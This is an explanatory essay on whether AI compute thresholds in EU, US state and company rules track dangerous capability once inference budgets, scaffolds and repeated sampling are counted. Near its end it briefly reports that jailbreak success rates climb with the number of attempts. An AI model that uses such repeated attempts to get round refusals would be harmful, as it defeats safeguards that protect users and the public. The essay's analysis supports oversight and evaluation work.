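# Do compute thresholds track dangerous AI capability once models are sampled repeatedly and run in scaffolds?

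## What compute thresholds are for, and what it means for them to track capability

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule or review applies to an AI model. It nearly always refers to training compute, the total computation used to produce the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is in effect a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, had one of 10^26. Both thresholds count total operations rather than operations per second, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the compute that goes into a model to the distance a car has travelled.

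Thresholds of this kind rest on the assumption that more training compute brings more dangerous capability. But suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. An evaluator gives it some hacking tasks in a closed test environment and allows 100,000 tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that a model reads and writes.) The model fails. A second evaluator allows the same model 50 million tokens per attempt, and it succeeds. The model is below the threshold in both tests because its training compute hasn't changed.

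The example is hypothetical, but the effect it illustrates is real. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the o1 model's score on a hard mathematics test rises as the model uses more computation to answer the questions.

### What can change while the weights stay the same

Inference compute is the computation spent on running a finished model. The amount depends greatly on whether one counts it per query, per task or over a whole deployment. A single request uses far less compute than a training run, but as Pistillo and colleagues point out, running a widely used model can in total take several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more compute than training it.

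There are several ways to improve a model's performance without changing its weights. The simplest is to raise the token budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may use on one attempt. Another is repeated sampling, which means running the model many times on the same task and keeping any attempt that succeeds. A third is to build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the improvement from extra inference compute "inference gain" and the improvement from scaffolds, tools and similar additions "systems gain". The two gains usually come together. For example, a scaffold that lets a model search a large body of code for flaws is of little use without enough tokens to do the search.

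Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a test. The score depends on how much of this work the tester does, so it should be reported with an elicitation baseline, which consists of the budget, scaffold, number of attempts and feedback the tester gave the model. The two evaluators in the example measured the same model under different baselines, so their results don't contradict each other.

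This also affects capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a specified dangerous ability, such as being able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Checking whether a model has reached one takes tests, rather than the arithmetic used for a compute threshold, so the result can depend on the tester's baseline.

### Why regulators chose training compute

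The main scientific reason is scaling laws, which relate training compute to a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions. If a developer increases compute together with the number of parameters (the individual weights) and the amount of data, the loss on unseen text falls smoothly, approximately as a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the error that can still be removed.

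In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute only "a very crude proxy for risk". Low loss is not dangerous in itself, and its link to capabilities can be uneven. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on arithmetic until the ability appeared rather abruptly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Pistillo and colleagues answer that such scoring is often appropriate, since a sum is either right or wrong. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, and training compute measures neither.

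The case for using training compute is therefore largely practical. A developer can calculate it easily from a model's specifications, and can estimate it before training because runs that use tens of thousands of chips have to be planned. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will get a worse model if its methods stay the same. Training compute also rises with cost. Heim and Koessler put the chip cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million and of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, on a rather optimistic assumption about rental prices, so most universities and small firms stay out of scope. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise gives the ease of identifying models in advance as the main reason laws use the measure.

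Capability tests measure something closer to what regulators care about, but they do badly on most of these counts. A developer can run them only once a model exists. Small changes in prompt wording can change the results, different testers use different methods, and a developer can pick the tests that suit it. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also much harder than proving that it has one.

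### The arithmetic of training and inference

Two rules of thumb put both sorts of compute on one scale. For training:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use this formula, which they credit to Kaplan and colleagues, to estimate the training compute of 809 models. For inference:

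compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter performs per token. Training takes about three times as much compute per token because each forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which works out how every parameter should change and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. The formula counts active parameters because some models, called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters on any given token. For these models, the training formula should also use the active count.

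Suppose the model in the example has 10^11 active parameters and was trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. One run of 50 million tokens uses 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7 = 10^19 FLOP, so turning failure into success took about a millionth of the training compute. On an Nvidia A100, a chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, the run would take about nine hours at full speed, and the training would take about 900 years.

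It would take a million such runs to use 10^25 FLOP. If a regulator added inference to the training total, this model would reach the European line only after 100,000 runs. Dividing one formula by the other cancels the parameter count, so a model's inference compute overtakes its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, which here is 45 trillion. A popular product may well process that many, but one person working on one task will not come close.

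For an agent, a model that acts step by step in a scaffold, the estimate of 10^19 is too high. At every step the agent receives the record of its work so far, and a token counter may count that text again each time. But the software caches its results for text the model has already processed, so re-reading that text takes much less compute than reading it the first time. The formula also leaves out the compute needed to relate each new token to a long preceding text. This omission lowers the estimate, but caching usually saves more compute than the formula leaves out when most of the 50 million tokens are re-read text.

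### The claim that a threshold is only a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds say that compute does not measure risk. Heim and Koessler call the threshold an "initial filter", and Pistillo and colleagues call it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". On this view, the threshold picks out a small group of models whose developers must then notify the regulator, run capability tests and assess risks. The results determine which safeguards a model needs, and a developer may drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires only online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the systemic risks they create.

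The AI researcher Sara Hooker, in a passage quoted by *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited function that a threshold can and should have. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is imprecise, since a threshold used as a filter can be imprecise and still useful, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that dangerous models may fall below the threshold. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, after which the tests can clear the model, whereas a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested. The filter argument therefore depends on few dangerous models falling below the threshold.

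Heim and Koessler foresaw part of the difficulty. They advise regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial training run, but to choose the threshold based on what finished systems such as ChatGPT can do. They say regulators might also set it an order of magnitude lower to leave room for better enhancements later. They thought enhancements were unlikely to match the gains from several generations of compute scaling. They wrote this in 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which reinforcement learning had made much better at using long stretches of inference. Their argument depends on whether one order of magnitude is still enough, which is an empirical question.

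Even critics of training-compute thresholds tend to keep them as a first filter. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the European, former American and emerging British regimes attach no obligations to inference, yet he still considers training-compute thresholds a useful pre-screen. Goemans and colleagues want to complement oversight of models rather than replace it. They also worry about the second stage, capability testing. If a developer fails to draw out what a model can do, the tests may clear a dangerous model that the compute threshold had correctly flagged.

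### Three tests of tracking

"Compute thresholds track dangerous capability" can mean at least three things, and a threshold may do well by one and badly by another.

Tracking capability can also mean having few misses, so that only a small share of the models that can do some specified dangerous thing fall below the threshold. That share is undefined until someone states an elicitation baseline, because the model in the example is a miss at 50 million tokens but not at 100,000. Ord gives a more extreme example, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when its inference compute is scaled up ten-thousandfold. He adds that with many techniques, more inference compute stops helping well before that point, though he saw laboratories raising this limit quickly. He argues that thresholds aim to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and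 that inference compute is part of how a model is used.

Tracking can also mean that compute ranks models correctly, so that a model with more training compute is generally more capable. The evidence for this depends on which models are compared. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute, but only 32% of the variation across all 809 models in their data, as measured by MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Within a single developer's range, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient at turning compute into score as models at the 10th. That gap is wider than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. Training compute can therefore separate very large models from very small ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two models is more capable when their compute differs by a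 factor of ten.

Pre-training compute is a better guide to the highest scores models reach than to the score of any individual model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated, on six benchmarks, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. That upper boundary rises consistently with compute, even though individual pre-trained models often score below smaller ones. The boundary is more useful for a filter than individual scores are, because the regulator wants to know what a model might be able to do. But both studies use standard benchmarks and don't test dangerous capabilities. They also don't vary the inference budget for a given model, so neither can show whether models keep the same ranking when one gets 500 times as many tokens as another.

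Finally, the relation between compute and capability has to stay stable over time, or a sensible threshold will pick out the wrong models a few years later. Mertens and colleagues find that matching a late-2024 score with early-2023 methods would have taken 7.5 times the compute. The change is larger at the bottom of the range. Among major developers, the smallest amount of compute that reaches a modest MMLU-Pro score fell fiftyfold between January 2023 and early 2025. Zhang and colleagues report more stability, with a performance ceiling that barely moves between periods on four of their six benchmarks but keeps advancing in mathematics. These findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues mostly compare openly available models across neighbouring periods of a few months, and a slow drift may not show up in comparisons that short.

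A regulator can respond to drift by changing the number. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the European threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because the same capability now takes less compute, but they also bring more and smaller developers within its scope, which is a reason to raise it. Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, would in principle correct for the drift, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now because there is no agreed way to measure it. These remedies suit drift that affects models generally. If the extra capability comes from how much a particular user is willing to spend on running a particular model, a single adjustment to the training threshold will be too large for some uses and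 too small for others.

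## What the thresholds in laws and company frameworks count

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, but the developer may try to show that it doesn't.

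Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must estimate its compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the calculation. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep track of the total for as long as it works on the model. The developer of a model classified as having systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers who neglect them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The guidelines are not binding,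 but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### How a capability finding can override the European number

A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The developer bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results or forecasts. The European Commission also strongly advises it to describe the tools the model is expected to use and its expected context length (how much text it can take in at once), so the Commission can consider some of what a scaffold adds. Safeguards don't help the argument, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the class, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

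For this argument, the Commission judges "high-impact" relative to the most advanced models of the time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next, even if its abilities haven't changed. A capability threshold instead describes an absolute ability, and a model that has it can still do harm after better models appear.

A model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold can also belong to the class, since the legal test is capability. But the Commission interprets the duty to notify more narrowly than the test. Until it adopts further criteria, developers must notify only if a model crosses the threshold or if they make a large enough modification to a model already in the class. If the model from the earlier example, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, matches the most advanced models when it gets 50 million tokens per attempt, it might already belong to the class, but its training compute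 would not oblige its developer to notify. The definition of high-impact capabilities does little to settle whether the model belongs, because it doesn't specify an inference budget at which to compare models.

The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria, starting with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the training compute, for which the Commission may substitute estimates of cost, time or energy. Later criteria include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it has access to and its number of users. A test in which a small model did something dangerous inside a good scaffold could therefore support a designation, but someone would first have to run that test on a model that did not have to be reported.

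The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that only a handful of companies were developing models in the class. By April 2026, Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and reported that the Commission had not committed to an update even though experts and EU governments had urged one. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises press coverage of an internal note. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to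 10^26 FLOP. That would spare many developers the paperwork by ending the duty to notify for every model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but some of these models may be the ones that gain most from a large inference budget.

A second European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model meets this criterion if its training compute exceeds that amount and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose the number because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gave 10^23 as the current figure in July 2026.

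Here too, a finding about what the model can do overrides the compute threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is out of scope if it can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 is in scope. Developers of models above this lower threshold have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

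### What the Commission counts as training compute

The count for the 10^25 threshold is cumulative. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, from pre-training and fine-tuning to the production of synthetic data, which is training material that a model has generated. If the developer goes on training the model after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model and the new compute adds to the old total. The model in the example would cross the line after another 10^24 FLOP of training. (For models outside the systemic-risk class, the count is narrower and covers only the compute that directly updates the weights.)

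The rule on synthetic data brings some inference compute into the total. A model generating training text is running inference, just as it does when answering a user, and the Commission counts that compute unless the resulting data is publicly accessible. The total also includes compute used to generate text that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

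Counting the compute used to generate training data can make a large difference. By the two rules of thumb given earlier, generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on a token takes about 6. If a model generates its own training data and the developer keeps one token in ten, each kept token takes about 20 operations per active parameter to produce and 6 to train on. Counting the generation therefore raises the total for this stage from 6 to 26 operations per active parameter for each kept token, more than four times as much. Reinforcement learning is similar, since the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer's software rewards the good ones. The guidelines include no worked example for it, but the general rule seems to count those attempts too.

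Developers don't have to count compute used for evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses), because these only diagnose the model. They also don't have to count failed experiments that taught the researchers something, or the training of auxiliary models such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning. Compute used to generate public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text.

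The exemption that matters most for tracking capability is for distillation, in which a developer trains a model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of another. The original model's training compute doesn't count towards the distilled model's total. If training the original took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and training the distilled model takes 10^24, the distilled model's total is 10^24 plus whatever compute the original used to generate non-public data for it. The distilled model could gain a good deal of the original's capability and still be about a factor of ten below the threshold.

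The figure is also an estimate. Developers may multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, or they may work from the model's architecture, for example with the formula based on parameters and tokens. An operation counts the same whatever its numerical precision. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. This error is small compared with the effects of distillation or a large inference budget, but it matters for any model deliberately trained close to the threshold.

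### When another company changes the model

Much of the work on a model happens outside the company that trained it. The European Commission regards a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. To make this checkable, the Commission again uses a compute threshold. The modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to train the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

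The Commission made the test relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. It conceded that few modifications would meet the criterion at the time. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, using more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the European test would allow over three times as much compute for modification before the duties moved to the modifier.

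Neither test counts scaffolding. A company that gives a finished model tools and memory and runs it for 50 million tokens per task has used no training compute, so it falls below the European threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute. It may have duties under other parts of the AI Act as the provider of an AI system, but this criterion won't make it the provider of a model with systemic risk.

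### The American order and the state laws that followed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold in government policy. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also set a separate threshold for computing clusters, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives as 10^20 operations per second together with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. This threshold counted a cluster's capacity rather than the operations a developer had performed on it. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The same machines could also run a finished model, but the order counted only their capacity for training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

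California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adopted the 10^26 figure. The law applies it to foundation models, which are broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who trains a foundation model above the threshold must publish a report about it before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

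SB 53 adds a revenue test for developers of models above its 10^26 compute threshold. Those whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, while the rest have only the lighter duties. A company whose models all fall below the compute threshold has no duties under SB 53, however high its revenue.

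New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such models at a cost of more than $5 million, which addressed the gap in the European guidelines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law and replaced the compute-cost test with a revenue test of $500 million.

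These state laws apply their compute thresholds more rigidly than the AI Act does. A developer above 10^26 FLOP can't get an exemption by showing that its model is weak, and California has no counterpart to the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting in 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Since the state threshold is ten times the European one, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP must go through risk assessment under the AI Act but is outside the scope of SB 53, even if evaluators find dangerous capabilities.

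### Effective compute as a trigger in company frameworks

Companies instead used compute to decide when to test a model again. Their early safety frameworks counted effective compute, so if a developer doubled the FLOP and also found methods that were twice as efficient, the count rose fourfold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations at every twofold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set the interval at fourfold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a target of sixfold. Over a hundredfold increase, these rules would have produced six rounds of testing at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

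Effective compute works better as a company's trigger for testing than as a legal threshold, because a company doesn't need an agreed way to measure it. The company can compare a new model with its own earlier ones, and if the estimate is somewhat off, it tests a little too early or too late. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company has passed its own trigger.

Two of the companies also recognized that a model can improve between training runs, so they set time limits for retesting. Anthropic's first version required tests every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools, and Google DeepMind aimed to test after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In its second version, of October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger and required a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. A time limit can lead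 a company to retest a model whose training compute has barely changed, but it doesn't measure how much the model has improved since the last test.

Anthropic's first version also included a safety margin. The company aimed for its tests to give warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous, so that training could continue while the evaluators worked. Heim and Koessler use the same reasoning when they suggest that regulators set a threshold an order of magnitude lower. A sixfold margin covers extra inference only if that inference improves capability by less than a sixfold increase in training compute would.

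Companies have since relied less on fixed multiples. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its twofold trigger with a description of the systems that need assessment. These include agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier of capability, and existing models whose deployment conditions change so much that earlier test results no longer apply. A new scaffold could meet either description without any new training. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework again. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision called for regular evaluation of its most powerful models and gave no multiple. Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from earlier versions of its policy, which it replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026.

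### The limits in a proposed treaty

The lowest thresholds come from a proposal that no government has adopted. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence until developers can do it safely, drafted an international agreement. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a post written during a fellowship with the team, describes its limits. The agreement would require declaration, approval and oversight of training runs above 10^22 FLOP. It would ban post-training (the further training that follows the main run) above 10^23 FLOP and any training run above 10^24 FLOP.

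MIRI's separate limit on post-training is useful because many models above 10^24 FLOP already exist, and a ban on new runs alone would let developers keep improving them. The limit is also far stricter than the European rule on modifications. For the model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the European threshold for modifications is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, thirty times MIRI's limit, and crossing it triggers paperwork and testing requirements rather than a ban.

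The upper limits can't be defended as first filters because they are bans, and no later test would exempt a harmless model above 10^24. MIRI's numbers are far below the training compute of today's largest models, which gives some protection against capability gained through inference. But none of the three limits applies to running a finished model, and Ruiloba Portilla wrote the post because that omission might undermine them.

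The table compares these rules. None of them counts the compute that people use to run a finished model after release.

| Rule | What it counts | Number | What crossing it triggers | Can a capability finding override it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Compute that directly updates the weights | 10^23 FLOP, plus a test of output type | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | Yes, in both directions |
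| EU, systemic risk | Cumulative training compute, including non-public synthetic data | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | Yes, in both directions |
| EU, modified model | Training compute of the modification | One-third of the original's | Modifier takes on a provider's duties | The number is only indicative |
| California SB 53 | Training and later modifications | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for heavier duties | Published reports, incident reports; a risk framework for large developers | No |
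| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Training compute | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue test | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | No |
| US order 14110 (revoked) | Training compute | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | Reports to the federal government | No |
| Early company frameworks | Effective compute since the last tests | 2× (OpenAI), 4× (Anthropic), 6× (Google DeepMind) | New capability tests | Tests decide the safeguards |
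| MIRI treaty proposal | Training compute | 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval; ban on post-training; ban on training | Not part of the limits |

### Are the thresholds silent on inference?

Ansari claims that all existing thresholds are "silent on inference" on the evidence of the European, American and British regimes alone. The British regime adds little support, because its code of practice isn't statutory and the UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. He doesn't discuss the state laws or the company frameworks, but including them would strengthen his claim, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act also base their thresholds on training compute.

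The European rule counts inference compute used to generate synthetic training data, but not compute that people use after a model's release, so the claim that thresholds exclude all inference is too broad. A developer that runs a model for 10^24 FLOP to produce non-public training data must add that amount to the total of the model it trains on the data. If customers use 10^24 FLOP to get answers from the same model, its total does not change. This distinction makes sense for a measure of the compute that went into the weights. It also means that when a developer trains a new model to get the same results with less inference compute than an earlier model needed, the European total includes at least the compute used to achieve that reduction.

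The AI Act also covers some of what its threshold leaves out. The criteria for designation include a model's tools and autonomy, and developers of models in the systemic-risk class must assess risks continuously throughout the model's life. If a better scaffold appears a year after release, the assessment must cover its effects. This duty applies only to models already in the class, however, so the law addresses gains from inference mainly in models that have already crossed the training threshold.

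No threshold in force under the AI Act or SB 53 is set per query or per deployment, and the RAISE Act won't add one in January. The closest is the AI Act's designation criterion based on reach, under which the Commission presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. More users generally means more total inference compute, but a user who asks for a recipe and one who uses 50 million tokens on a single hacking task each count as one user.

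## How repeated sampling raises a model's success rate

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can take different routes, and one may succeed where the other fails. The first evaluator in the earlier example, whose model failed within 100,000 tokens, could have run it again. Five hundred such attempts would use 50 million tokens, as many as the second evaluator's single long run, and would take about a millionth of the model's training compute.

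### One task and many attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, a model's chance of success on each attempt, is 0.01, the model has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. For any small p, 1/p attempts give a chance of about 63%, and three times as many give about 95%. If p is ten times smaller, the model needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance.

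An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The obvious method is to run n attempts, count the c successes and put c/n into the formula in place of p. For k above 1, this gives a result that is too low on average, because overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use an unbiased estimator, which they credit to Chen and colleagues:

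pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. If one attempt out of ten succeeds, half of the possible groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%, whereas the obvious method gives 41%. The estimator only works for k up to n, so an evaluator who has run 100 attempts can't use it to estimate pass@1,000.

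### Why a set of tasks behaves differently

Evaluators usually report the average of pass@k over many tasks, also called coverage. This average doesn't follow the formula for a single task. For example, on a test of ten tasks, a model might have p = 0.5 on two tasks, p = 0.01 on three and p = 0 on the other five.

| Attempts per task | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% |
| 10 | 22.8% |
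| 100 | 39.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% |

The average one-attempt success rate is 0.103. With that rate, the single-task formula predicts near-certain success at 100 attempts, but the true figure is 39%. The formula's prediction is too high because extra attempts don't help on tasks the model already solves or on tasks it can't solve at all.

The three tasks with p = 0.01 contribute only 0.3 percentage points to the one-attempt score. A second model that could never solve those three tasks, but was otherwise the same, would score 10.0% instead of 10.3%, a difference few evaluators would notice. At 1,000 attempts, the first model would score 50% and the second 20%. If the three tasks are the dangerous ones, the one-attempt score provides almost no information about the risk.

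The average stops rising at 50% because more attempts don't help when p is exactly zero. But an evaluator can't tell zero from a very small probability. A model with p = 0.000001 on a task has a 99% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row, so a curve that looks flat at 10,000 attempts could start to rise again at a million.

### The experiments with thousands of attempts

An experiment by Brown and colleagues drew attention to this effect in language models, although coding benchmarks had already used pass@k for years. They tested models on five sets of problems: two sets of math word problems and one each of formal proofs, competitive programming problems and real software bugs. On the first four sets, they gave Llama-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters 10,000 attempts at each problem. Every attempt used the same prompt and settings, and the model could not see its earlier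 attempts.

The bug-fixing test, SWE-bench Lite, takes longer because the model has to read and edit a body of code, so researchers ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct in a scaffold and made 250 attempts per bug. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43% with one attempt.

Some very weak models gained even more. Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters, solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million, went from 0.27% to 57% on one of the mathematics sets, where the researchers checked only the final answer. But repeated sampling helps only if a model has some chance of success in a single attempt. Every model in the Pythia family scored zero on the programming problems, even after 10,000 attempts, and Brown and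 colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

Coverage in these experiments often rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 100 attempts to 1,000 added about as much as going from 10 to 100. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a similar relation between accuracy and inference compute from a theoretical model in which a language model searches through a network of skills.

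### How small probabilities add up to a power law

Brown and colleagues also fitted a formula to their curves. In a slightly rearranged form, it is:

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and test. When coverage is close to 100%, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of tasks the model still fails. Like the scaling laws for training, the formula is a power law. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts roughly halve the failure rate, so a model that fails 20% of tasks at 100 attempts fails 10% at 1,000 and 5% at 10,000.

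This is puzzling because the failure rate on a single task falls exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed the exponential fall on individual mathematics problems and showed that the power law comes from the spread of p across tasks. After k attempts, the model has solved most tasks with p well above 1/k, so the remaining failures are mostly on tasks with p below about 1/k. How fast the average improves therefore depends on how many tasks have a very small p.

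Suppose a model's chance p of solving a task in one attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a large set of tasks. The average chance of failing all k attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). The model fails 10% of tasks after 9 attempts and 1% after 99, whereas on a single task with p = 0.5 it would fail all 9 attempts 0.2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate falls as a power law in k with exponent b if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), and, under mild conditions, only then. When b is smaller, more tasks are nearly impossible and the average failure rate falls more slowly.

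The explanation also covers cases where the power law fails. Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed Hughes and colleagues' data on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. For most models, the success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it rose faster than a power law because no request in the set was nearly impossible and the attackers got an answer to every one within their budget. In the ten-task example, the success rate rises more slowly than a power law because half the tasks have p = 0.

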